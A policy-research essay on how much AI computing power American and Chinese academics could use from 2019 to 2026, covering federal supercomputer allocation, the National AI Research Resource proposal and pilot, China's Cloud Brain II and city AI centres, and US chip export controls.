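In Pilz and colleagues' data, American machines had about five times the 16-bit performance of Chinese ones by March 2025. The ratio was nearly eight to one if each chip is counted at the fastest precision it supports. By that measure, the United States had the equivalent of 850,000 Nvidia H100s, the most common chip in such machines by 2024, and China had the equivalent of 110,000.

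Epoch AI has since reached a similar result by working out where AI chips ended up, using customs records and estimates of domestic production rather than looking for individual machines. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, which gives the results of October 2026, reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself.

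Smuggling makes China's computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, implying a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so China would have about 12 percent. Even the highest smuggling estimate would raise China's share to only about a sixth.

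Chinese secrecy adds to the doubt. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify. But China would need several times its estimated capacity to match the United States, and an undercount that large is unlikely because two different methods give similar shares.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). This is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

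The American lead in computing power for AI is much larger and much better documented in 2026 than it was in 2020. A researcher who extrapolated the trends from 2019 to 2022 would have expected China to catch up within a few years.

### Who owned the machines?

In data from Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputing doubled to about 80 percent between 2019 and 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The rest had mixed ownership. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines than governments do.

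Summit, with 27,648 V100 GPUs, was the most powerful AI supercomputer of 2019 and 2020. The US Department of Energy owned it and had built it for many kinds of science. At 40 percent of its peak speed, the rate that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs, Summit could have trained GPT-3, the largest language model of the day, in under three days. But the government used it mainly for other research.

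Companies then outspent governments. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, while the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year. Over six years, that is nearly 400-fold for companies and less than 50-fold for the public sector. In early 2025 the largest public machine, El Capitan, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, the largest company machine. El Capitan cost about $600 million, and the hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion.

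This change in ownership helps explain the change in national shares. Germany, Japan and Britain had been strong in public supercomputing, and they lost ground as companies took over. The United States gained because most of the companies were American. In 2019 three of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, already had 68 percent of the global cloud market, according to figures from the research firm Gartner that Pilz and colleagues cite. These companies had the data centres, customers and money to buy AI chips in large numbers when demand for AI grew.

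The market figures support Crumpler's assumption that the United States had an advantage in cloud services. But the cloud companies rented to customers in many countries and kept part of their capacity for their own products, so their market share does not measure how much computing power American researchers could use.

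## What computing could American academics use, and what did Washington do about it?

In 2020 the US government owned Summit, then the most powerful AI supercomputer, and academics who won a competition could use it for free. But researchers asked for about three times as much time on federal machines as the government could provide, and the machines open to most of them were too small to train a large language model. Congress ordered a plan for a national research resource. By 2026 a pilot version had served about 900 research teams and educators, on much less money than its planners asked for.

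### How did a researcher get time on a federal machine?

University researchers who needed more computing power than their campus had usually applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American academic science. Its XSEDE programme allocated time on eight systems, housed at Indiana University and the supercomputing centres in Texas, Pittsburgh and San Diego. *How the United States Can Increase Access to Supercomputing* (Omaar 2020), a study for the Center for Data Innovation, gives the fullest account of how this worked.

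Researchers applied to XSEDE for service units, each roughly an hour's work by one processor core. Most applicants already had a peer-reviewed grant and needed only machine time. Those without a grant went through an extra review. Applicants could also ask expert staff for help, which many needed because software written for one computer rarely runs well on thousands of processors.

XSEDE's machines for AI were small. Bridges-AI in Pittsburgh had 88 GPUs and Comet in San Diego had 288. Bridges-AI used Nvidia V100s, the chip OpenAI used for GPT-3, and training GPT-3 on it would have taken about three years at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed. It could have trained smaller models, such as Tsinghua University's CPM, which took two weeks on 64 V100s.

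The Department of Energy had much larger machines but supported far fewer projects. Its INCITE programme gave out 60 percent of the time on Summit, in Tennessee, and on Theta, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. INCITE had supported just over 700 projects in 15 years.

Both programmes had to turn down most of what researchers asked for. Requests for XSEDE time in 2019 were more than three times the supply, and had grown more than tenfold since 2010. INCITE's applicants for 2020 also asked for more than three times what the programme planned to award. These ratios are only a rough measure of need, because some applicants may have asked for more than they needed in case their request was cut, and some researchers may not have applied because they expected a refusal.

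AI researchers also competed with every other science for shared computing time. In 2019 mathematics and the physical sciences received 52 percent of XSEDE's service units, biology 23 percent, engineering 13 percent, the earth sciences 9 percent and computer science 3 percent. Computer science's small share suggests that the people who develop new AI methods got little of that time. It is not AI's total share, because XSEDE did not record how much of its time went to AI, and Omaar found AI projects in many fields, including one on simulating proteins and another on finding patterns in letters written between 1889 and 1940.

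XSEDE also valued time on a machine by the machine's score on the TOP500 test, so service units were a poor measure of how much AI work a machine could do.

Federal spending had moved towards the largest machines. NSF's yearly spending on high-performance computing, adjusted for inflation, fell by about half between 2010 and 2019, to $167 million, while the Energy Department's rose by about 90 percent, to more than $520 million. Omaar thought this was the wrong balance for AI and that medium-sized machines on campuses would suit academics better than a few giant ones, because most academic AI projects needed only tens or hundreds of processors but had to run their computations many times. Crumpler's paper and the Stanford proposal presented academic needs differently. Both measured universities against the cost of Google's chatbot Meena.

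### What else could academics use?

In March 2020 the White House, the Energy Department and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. Government laboratories, universities and companies donated time on their machines, and researchers anywhere could apply to use it for projects on the virus. The consortium showed that the government could quickly pool public and private computing, but it did not help AI researchers working on other subjects.

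NSF also ran CloudBank, which helped its grant holders rent computers from commercial cloud companies. The rental fees still normally came out of the research grant.

Anyone else could rent at the list price. Amazon charged about $3 an hour for one V100 in 2020. At 30 percent of its peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, a single V100 would take about 2.3 million hours to do GPT-3's training, so the bill for one run would be:

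2.3 million hours × $3 ≈ $7 million.

That is in the middle of the $5 million to $10 million range Fei-Fei Li cited. Small experiments were affordable, since a graduate student could rent eight of these chips for a week for about $4,000. But universities could not afford the largest models, and repeating medium-sized experiments many times was expensive.

### Could Summit have trained GPT-3?

Summit had 27,648 V100s, so its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers use was:

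27,648 × 125 trillion ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

(A footnote in the paper by Pilz and colleagues gives a figure ten times too high, but their table has the right one.) GPT-3's training took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. If Summit had worked at 30 percent of its peak, which is more cautious than the 40 percent that Pilz and colleagues assume, the run would have taken:

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁸ × 0.3) ≈ 303,000 seconds, or 3.5 days.

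That is about 1 percent of the machine's year, and no more than an ordinary INCITE project might have received. The programme had 700 projects in 15 years, or about 47 a year. If 47 projects had shared INCITE's part of Summit equally, each would have had the equivalent of the whole machine for 4.7 days.

The calculation leaves out several difficulties:

- The chips would probably have worked less efficiently. Google's paper on its PaLM model estimates that OpenAI ran GPT-3 at about 21 percent of peak speed, which would stretch the run on Summit to five days.
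- The model would not have fitted on one chip. GPT-3's weights fill 350 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and most of Summit's GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory. Each copy of the model would have needed at least 22 chips, and in practice many more, all exchanging data constantly.
- Nobody trains a large model only once. Developers run many smaller tests first, and they lose time to crashes and mistakes.
- Few academic groups had the engineers or the software to run one training job on thousands of chips.
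- Every other project on Summit would have had to stop.

Even if these problems had made the work take five times as long, it would have been done in less than three weeks. The United States therefore had a public machine that could train the largest language model of 2020. For a single project of that size, computing was scarce because the government chose to use the machine for other things.

A different allocation of Summit's hours could have supported a few large academic AI projects a year without much harm to other sciences, but it could not have met the ordinary needs of thousands of AI researchers. Researchers already wanted three times the available hours, so more time for AI would have meant less for fusion, climate or drug research.

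### Did some states have machines but too little research money?

Omaar also asked where in the country the shortage was worst. The study measured each state's access by the number of XSEDE service units its researchers used per resident between 2017 and 2019, and compared this with per-resident spending on computer science research at 161 universities. The table shows the states Omaar chose as examples.

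| | More funding for computer science | Less funding for computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Much use of shared machines | Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Illinois | California, Colorado, Oklahoma |
| Little use of shared machines | Alabama, Georgia, Indiana, Utah | Arkansas, South Dakota, Wyoming |

Neighbouring universities in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had joined together to run large computing centres, which helped them attract staff and grants. The University of Arkansas, by contrast, had a machine with 20 GPUs. The University of Montana won $400,000 for a small cluster that its computing director compared to what other universities had 15 years earlier.

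Omaar recommended that new machines go first to states like Georgia and Utah, where researchers had grants but little computing. More hardware would do little in states that already had plenty of computing, because universities there either had research money and were using the machines, or were held back by a lack of research money. Colorado had a world-class centre for atmospheric research but ranked 28th for computer science research at its top institutions, and Oklahoma ranked 42nd.

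The classification has weaknesses. Omaar assumed that researchers who used more XSEDE time had better access to computing, but some may have used little because their own university had a good machine. Indiana counts as a low-use state although Indiana University hosted one of XSEDE's four sites. California, the home of Stanford and Berkeley, probably looks short of funding because the study divided funding by the state's large population. The Center for Data Innovation's own *RFI Response National AI Research Resource* (2021) acknowledged that the map covered only some academic researchers, and that little had been written about what computing AI researchers needed.

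*First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), gives better evidence that research money was short. It reports that in 2018 NSF spent $165 million on core AI research and left another $185 million of highly rated proposals unfunded. The researchers behind those proposals lacked money for students and staff as well as for computing, so free machine time alone would not have let most of them do the work.

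### How did Stanford's proposal become law?

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) began campaigning for a National Research Cloud in 2019. It persuaded the presidents and provosts of 22 leading universities to sign a joint letter to the President and Congress. In March 2020, HAI wrote that it was holding the letter back because the universities had to deal with the pandemic. VentureBeat reported that the universities had sent the letter in 2019, but HAI is the better source on its own letter.

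John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li published the proposal without waiting for the letter. They wrote that only a few companies could afford modern AI research, citing the nearly $1.5 million of computing that Google had used to train Meena.

Their research cloud would have combined affordable computing, government data that researchers could analyse securely, and expert help. They considered the data as important as the computing. They imagined researchers using Medicare records to find ways to cut health costs, and weather data to forecast harvests. They asked for a task force to plan the cloud but didn't say how much the cloud would cost. In a separate 2019 proposal, VentureBeat reports, they had urged the government to spend $12 billion a year for a decade on all kinds of AI.

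NSCAI took up the idea within days. Its recommendations of March 2020 cite the Stanford post and propose a National AI Research Resource, the name that lasted (usually shortened to NAIRR). NSCAI wanted Congress to do two things:

- set up a task force, under NSF and the White House science office, to decide within 180 days who should own the resource, who should govern it, what it should offer and how to pay for it;
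- provide $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot.

It also wanted to double federal spending on non-defence AI research to about $2 billion, with $450 million of the increase going to NSF, partly to expand CloudBank.

The commissioners seem to have underestimated the cost of large models. They wrote that a leading-edge model needed tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, when Meena had already cost more than a million. At Amazon's list price, their whole first-year budget of $25 million would have paid for three or four training runs the size of GPT-3's, which OpenAI announced two months later. But it would also have paid for a great many of the smaller experiments that Omaar thought typical of academic AI.

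In June 2020 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, joined House members of both parties in introducing a bill to create the task force. More than 20 organisations backed the idea, including Stanford and Ohio State University, the nonprofits Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI, and four companies that sold computing or the chips for it: Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

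Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, according to Stanford HAI. The same act contained the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI work. Congress had authorised a plan for a research resource but had not yet provided any computing.

NSCAI's final report followed in March 2021 and asked for far more money. Its chapter *Accelerating AI Innovation* recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, close to what the government spent on biomedical research. This would include a national infrastructure for AI research, with computing, data and places to test systems. The chapter also called for companies to put $1 billion over five years into a nonprofit that would widen access to AI research and training.

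### What did the task force recommend?

According to NSF, the government set up the task force in June 2021. It first met on 29 July, with members from government, universities and companies. Congress had given it until May 2022 to report, according to Digital Watch's *US National AI Research Resource Task Force holds first meeting*.

The task force published its final plan in January 2023, nearly three years after the Stanford post. It proposed a network of computers and datasets from many providers. Researchers would reach the network through a single website, and an independent organisation would run it under NSF's supervision. The plan put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, of which about $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources.

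Congress did not provide the $2.6 billion. President Biden instead required a pilot by executive order, and NSF opened it in January 2024. Axios (2024) reported that it would last two years. The pilot depends heavily on contributions in kind. Fourteen other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits provide computing time, models, data and training, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). Researchers apply through one website, much as they did for XSEDE.

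President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in 2025, but an NSF spokesman said the pilot was still running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. That July, Trump's AI Action Plan recommended building a permanent organisation to run the service.

### How much did China have to do with it?

Supporters of the resource often mentioned foreign rivals, but their detailed arguments were about a gap inside the United States. Etchemendy and Li warned about America's position "on the global stage" without naming another country. NSCAI's recommendations of March 2020 refer to "competitors" who were spending more on AI, but their discussion of the research resource describes a divide between "haves" in American companies and "have nots" in American universities. The commissioners feared that research would shift towards what companies could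 sell, and that universities would become worse at training the next generation.

At an event in June 2020, VentureBeat reports, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice asked Li how the United States could lead when China had more data and fewer worries about privacy. Li answered that some valuable work, such as rare-disease research and drug discovery, did not need huge amounts of data. The exchange did not address whether Chinese researchers had more computing power. Omaar cited the European Union's plan to spend €8 billion over a decade as an example of foreign investment in supercomputers.

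In its final report, NSCAI called American complacency dangerous "against the backdrop of China's state directed AI progress", but most of the harms it described were domestic. New companies could not afford to train models, large firms bought up the successful startups, and five coastal cities had captured more than 90 percent of the growth in jobs in innovative industries.

In 2026 supporters still emphasized different reasons for making the resource permanent. Senator Todd Young, a Republican sponsor of the bill to do so, said in a statement that the country could not "cede leadership in AI development to China", according to FedScoop. The bill's House sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

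Competition with China therefore gave the sponsors a reason to act quickly, and probably helped them win votes for a measure in a defence act. But they could show that academics lacked computing power without mentioning China.

The Center for Data Innovation told the task force in 2021 that a computing resource meant to promote innovation would support different projects from one meant to promote competitiveness. AI for construction and AI for manufacturing can both produce useful discoveries, it argued, but countries compete mainly in manufactured goods, so a programme meant to beat foreign rivals should favour manufacturing. The Center recommended separate schemes for the two purposes: competitive awards of computing time to academics in any field, and vouchers for companies whose projects fitted a national strategy.

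### Would public money go to the cloud companies?

The best-known objection to the resource came from AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study the social effects of technology, in *Democratize AI?* (2021), their submission to the task force. They argued that a few large companies controlled the computing the resource would need, so public money meant to widen access would end up subsidising those companies (FedScoop, *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*). They asked the task force to pause and consider other ways of investing in AI, and they wanted controls on how researchers used government data. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, said the plan would be "a large subsidy" unless the government changed it fundamentally (TelecomTV, *US data scientists warn AI research task force*).

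The proposal's history gave them some grounds for suspicion. Amazon, Google and IBM had backed the 2020 bill. NSCAI's members included people from four companies that rent out computing: Andrew Jassy, who then ran Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. NSCAI recommended relying on partnerships with companies, partly to avoid the high initial cost of a government-run data centre.

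Supporters, including three people from Stanford's institute, replied in an opinion article for The Hill that the government should pay for academics to use commercial clouds in the short term while it built public machines for the long term. They were also answering critics on the other side, who thought the government was doing too much and should just buy cloud time from private companies.

The Center for Data Innovation proposed a similar mixture, modelled on American public broadcasting. At the time, Congress funded a nonprofit corporation that supported local stations and national programmes but owned no stations. A corporation for AI computing could likewise pay for machines on university campuses and for a national research cloud, and each university could decide whether to join the cloud.

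The government has good technical reasons to own at least some of the machines. According to Omaar, clouds work best for jobs that split into independent pieces and for demand that rises and falls, because the customer pays only for the hours used. Jobs whose processors must constantly exchange results, such as training a large model, run better on a dedicated machine with a fast internal network. Cloud companies' charges for moving data can also take up part of a research budget. With three applicants for every available hour, a public machine would seldom stand idle, so the government would gain little from the cloud's flexibility. Hardware loses its value in three to five years, however, so a government that buys machines once and then stops paying will soon have an obsolete service.

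The pilot has not become the subsidy Whittaker feared, because companies have contributed computing to it rather than selling it. They may still benefit if a generation of students learns to use their products. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, remained sceptical after the pilot began, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). Relying on gifts is also risky, because the companies decide how much to give and can stop. Whittaker's objection would become more serious if Congress provided money on the scale of the 2023 plan and NSF spent most of it on commercial clouds.

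### What has the government paid for by 2026?

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it and the Texas Advanced Computing Center would run a permanent operations centre for the resource. NSF will pay $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The centre will run the website where researchers apply, train and advise users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing. In its call for proposals, NSF ruled out using the money to buy or run the machines that researchers use. The centre also cannot choose which new machines to fund.

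By then the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states over two and a half years, up from 400 in 48 states after 18 months. The later total averages about 360 a year, many times the number of projects INCITE used to support, though a typical pilot project may have received far less computing. These totals measure how widely NSF has spread the resource, but not how much time each team received or how many applicants got nothing.

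NSF is also trying to spread computing around the country, as Omaar had recommended. In August 2026 it announced $100 million for hubs that states, universities, companies and charities will run together. The table compares these awards with the earlier proposals.

| Proposal or award | Date | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, first year of a pilot | March 2020 | $25 million | $25 million |
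| Omaar, federal supercomputing for all sciences | December 2020 | $10 billion over five years | $2 billion |
| Task force, full research resource | January 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | about $430 million |
| NSF, regional hubs | August 2026 | $100 million | – |
| NSF, operations centre | September 2026 | $35 million over five years | $7 million |

The two awards of 2026 total $135 million, about 5 percent of what the task force wanted. The operations centre's yearly budget is less than a third of what NSCAI proposed for the first year of a pilot. NSCAI made that proposal before GPT-3 existed and before the price of a leading model rose many times over.

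The comparison somewhat understates federal support because it leaves out the computing that agencies and companies donate and the machines that the government buys through other budgets. For example, NSF is paying for a new national computing facility in Texas. Texas Advanced Computing Center head Dan Stanzione expects it to provide the computing that the resource's users will need for large projects. But even the full plan would not have given academics as much computing as companies have. Its $2.6 billion is little more than a third of what the hardware for one company machine, Colossus, had cost by early 2025.

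Congress has still not passed a law establishing the resource permanently. A bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, passed the House Science Committee in September 2024 but went no further before that Congress ended. Members of both parties reintroduced it in the House in 2025 and in the Senate in 2026. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the new version by 29 votes to 0.

The full House had not voted on the research resource bill by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said the bill might become part of a larger AI package, with a vote in December. That could make it harder to pass, because the package's original draft would also override state laws on how companies develop AI models, and that provision has drawn more opposition than any other. The research resource itself has met almost no opposition in committee.

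The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November 2026 that Obernolte still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*). If Congress does not pass the CREATE AI Act by then, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it for a third time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will have to vote separately on the money for computing.

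## What computing could Chinese researchers use?

In September 2020 a public laboratory in Shenzhen installed a machine for AI research that was nearly 100 times as fast as Bridges-AI, the AI machine that American academics could apply to use through XSEDE. It is much less clear how many Chinese researchers could use it. By 2023 Chinese professors were complaining, as Stanford had in 2020, that only large companies could afford to train the biggest models. China's AI machines also depended on American chips or American chip-making technology, so the US government could restrict the supply.

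### The national supercomputing centres

China had national supercomputing centres in cities including Guangzhou, Wuxi, Jinan and Shenzhen. A network called CNGrid pooled several supercomputers and offered them to researchers in all subjects, much as XSEDE did in the United States. Chi, Xiao and Zhao (2020), in *Platform Services in the National High-Performance Computing Environment of China*, reported that only a small share of CNGrid's users were skilled with supercomputers. Most knew their own subject well but had almost no idea how to use a supercomputer for it, so CNGrid built websites that made access easier.

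These centres were of limited use for AI, since the two fastest machines, in Wuxi and Guangzhou, had no GPUs. Cost was another obstacle. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's world-beating supercomputer fails to impress some potential clients*, a Peking University professor complained in 2014 about the price of time on Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou. The machine was then running at 34 percent of its capacity. By 2019 the Guangzhou centre had opened seven branches in the province, and companies such as the appliance maker Midea were using it to simulate their designs (Li Wenfang, China Daily, 2019). The 2014 reports of idle capacity are therefore weak evidence about 2020.

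### Cloud Brain II

Pengcheng Laboratory had a machine much better suited to AI. The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up the laboratory in 2018, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by MERICS, a German think tank on China. Its Cloud Brain system had 100 petaflop/s of computing power in late 2019, according to SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*. On 15 September 2020, the laboratory and Huawei installed the much larger Cloud Brain II in a Shenzhen industrial park (Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020)).

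The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, describes the machine in a presentation, *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*. It had 4,096 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, each with a peak of 256 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about twice as many as Nvidia's V100:

4,096 × 256 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,050 petaflop/s.

Cloud Brain II's peak speed was 30 percent of Summit's, but it was for AI, while Summit served every science. Running at 30 percent of its own peak, Cloud Brain II could have done the computing for GPT-3 in less than 12 days. Its chips also did well in a standard speed test in June 2021, when 1,024 of them trained an image-recognition network in 0.65 minutes, compared with 0.58 minutes for the same number of Nvidia's newer A100s. But a short test on a well-known network does not show how easily researchers could run their own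 programs.

Gao's presentation also gives some idea of who got time on the machine. The laboratory and its partners used it to train large models, including PanGu-α. Other researchers could get access through contests, including a software contest that offered more than 80 petaflop/s to over 5,000 entrants. If all of them had worked at once, each would have had 16 trillion operations per second, about an eighth of a single V100. The laboratory also ran sessions in which developers adapted existing models to Huawei's software, and held workshops at nine universities.

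Contests and workshops train students well but are a poor substitute for regular computing time for research. Gao describes no open application process like XSEDE's and gives no number of academic projects. A researcher who worked with Pengcheng Laboratory could probably use far more computing than most American academics, but there is no evidence that an ordinary Chinese professor could.

### Other routes to computing

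The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave some academics access to computing through joint projects such as Wu Dao. Academics outside such projects had to use campus machines or rent computing power from a company's cloud.

Little is known about what Chinese researchers paid for computing in 2020, but one campus price list is available from 2024. HKUST(GZ)'s *Resource Pricing (HPC Phase I & II)* (2024) sets a rate of 1.60 yuan an hour for shared use of an Nvidia A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. At that rate, eight A800s would cost about 2,150 yuan, or $300, for a week. Eight older V100s cost about $4,000 a week at Amazon's list price in 2020. The price list shows that some Chinese academics could run medium-sized experiments at low cost, but not that computing was cheaper in China, because the comparison is between a university's internal price and a commercial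 one.

In 2020 the Chinese government also promoted "new infrastructure", an investment programme that included data centres for AI. That July the AI company SenseTime began building a computing platform in Shanghai (Ding 2020, *SenseTime Builds AI Computing Platform in Shanghai Amid 'New Infrastructure' Push*). In early 2021 the city of Xuchang, in Henan province, agreed with Huawei to build an AI centre for 1.5 billion yuan ($232 million) (Yicai Global, *Huawei to Help Build AI Center in China's Henan Province*). By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning such centres, according to MERICS.

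Some of the city centres served academics directly. Li Panpan reported in *Huawei helps build a new AI computing center* that when Tianjin's centre opened, with a planned 300 petaflop/s, 23 of its 58 contracted users were universities and research institutes. In 2022 the government began to connect the centres by launching a national AI computing network, mainly for research organisations and industrial firms (SHINE's *Interconnected national AI computing network debuts* (2022)). Gao expected that people would soon buy computing as they buy electricity, without caring where it comes from.

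Crumpler was therefore right that the Chinese government was worried about computing power and acting on that worry. But cities opened most of these centres after 2020, so they did little to help Chinese researchers in the years when the American debate began.

### How much did China depend on American chips?

According to data from Pilz and colleagues, Nvidia's V100 chip provided more than 90 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2021. Most Chinese universities and companies could still buy the V100 in 2020, and the teams behind CPM and other early Chinese models bought it.

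Huawei's Ascend 910 was the main Chinese alternative, but it did not make China independent of foreign suppliers. Huawei designed the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it, according to CSET. TSMC used its 7-nanometre process, one of the most advanced at the time. Chip designers and factories everywhere also relied on American software and equipment.

The US government used this dependence against particular organisations first and against China as a whole later.

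| Date | Target | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and other AI firms | Licence for all goods under American export law |
| May 2020 | Huawei | Licence for foreign-made chips that Huawei designed |
| August 2020 | Huawei | Licence for almost any foreign-made chip |
| December 2020 | Chipmaker SMIC and several universities | Licence for all goods under American export law |
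| April 2021 | Four national supercomputing centres and three chip designers | The same |
| October 2022 | All of China | Licence for advanced AI chips and chip-making tools |
| October 2023 | All of China | Wider range of chips, and more countries |

Until 2022 the American government restricted exports mainly through the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send goods covered by American export law to any listed organisation, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually refuses to grant one.

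The early restrictions had little to do with a lead in research. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) accused the AI firms of enabling the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) listed SMIC because of the company's links to China's military industry. It also added Beijing Institute of Technology, Tianjin University and three other universities, mostly for alleged work for the Chinese military. The bureau added four of China's national supercomputing centres in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021).

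### How could an American rule apply to a chip from Taiwan?

TSMC continued to supply Huawei after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. American export law covered all goods of American origin, but foreign goods only if they contained enough controlled American content or were the direct product of certain American technology. A chip made in Taiwan could meet neither condition. SenseTime, which was added to the list in October 2019, may therefore still have had access to some Nvidia chips, since TSMC made those too.

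The bureau extended the law in May 2020 with a change to its *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). For a chip such as the Ascend 910, the new rule worked like this:

1. Huawei designs the chip and sends the design to a factory outside the United States.
2. The factory makes the chip with equipment that is itself a product of listed American technology or software. The equipment need not come from America, but it must be essential to production. Testing machines count.
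3. The factory knows that the chip will go to Huawei.
4. The chip now falls under American export law, and the factory needs an American licence to ship it.

The factory could ship chips without a licence until 14 September 2020 if it had started making them before 15 May. Cloud Brain II arrived at its site on 15 September. Pengcheng Laboratory had its chips, but Huawei could no longer order more from TSMC without a licence.

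The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy other companies' chips. In August the bureau closed this gap with its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). A supplier now needed a licence if Huawei was the buyer or user of a chip, or if the chip would go into equipment that Huawei made or ordered. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) explains that it no longer mattered who had designed the chip. The bureau also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, over half of them cloud-computing units. Huawei's cloud therefore could not freely buy Nvidia chips to rent to Chinese researchers.

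SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, was the obvious replacement for TSMC, but the restrictions of December 2020 made it harder for SMIC to take over. For most goods, the bureau would decide case by case whether suppliers could sell to SMIC. It would normally refuse equipment needed only for chips of 10 nanometres or below, a category that included the Ascend 910's generation.

These measures slowed Huawei without stopping it. CSET found that it later brought out chips comparable to Nvidia's A100.

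### What changed after 2022?

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to restrict chip sales to China based on the chips' capabilities, regardless of the buyer. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China, but in October 2023 the Commerce Department widened the rules to cover them. MERICS reports that the department also required licences for sales to 43 more countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting the chips indirectly. Nover reported in *Nvidia delays could slow down China at a crucial time* that by 2025 the H20 was the most powerful Nvidia chip Chinese companies could legally buy, and that the server maker H3C had warned that it was running out.

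Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from cloud companies. The Commerce Department was considering limits on these rentals when MERICS published its study.

### Were Chinese researchers short of computing?

There is almost no direct evidence of what computing Chinese researchers could use in 2020. Nobody seems to have surveyed Chinese AI academics about it, and there is no Chinese figure to compare with XSEDE's three hours requested for every hour available. The clearest complaints came later, after the general chip controls began.

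In August 2023 several academics spoke about the problem at a conference in Shanghai (JW Insights' *Chinese Universities' LLM research is being held back*). He Lianghua of Tongji University said that universities struggled to buy the computing that large language models need. Qiu Xipeng of Fudan University, whose team had built a chatbot called MOSS, thought it inevitable that companies would do the most advanced work on such models, and pointed out that the same thing had happened in the United States. Like Crumpler, he believed that universities had the advantage of a longer view.

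These remarks come from a few people at one event, but nothing in them suggests that Chinese academics had better access to computing power than American academics did.

Companies also ran short of computing power. Fortune (June 2024) reported that Chinese firms were rationing their AI services and that the video platform Kuaishou had limited the number of users. In April 2026 MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu had outages and raised prices, according to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). Much of this shortage came from customer demand, since AI agents use tens or hundreds of times as much computing as ordinary chatbots. The shortage does not directly show how much computing was left for research.

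At the same time, some public centres stood idle. Che (2024), in *Tech war*, reported three reasons:

- Local governments built centres to help their economies, often far from the main technology cities and without a plan for running them.
- Some centres were too small for the work customers wanted to do.
- Officials told many public projects to prefer Chinese chips. These worked only with certain models, and engineers found it hard to connect chips from different makers into large clusters.

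A former SenseTime manager told Che that a company wanting to train or use a foreign model needed Nvidia chips, so the government's machines were no help. Che also cites an official report that private servers used less than 5 percent of their capacity, but that figure covers ordinary processors (CPUs) and is weak evidence about AI chips.

China could have idle machines and a shortage of computing power at the same time. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, described both problems in early 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. MERICS reports that Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thought too many organisations were building their own models, which spread China's computing power too thinly. He wanted the state to concentrate it.

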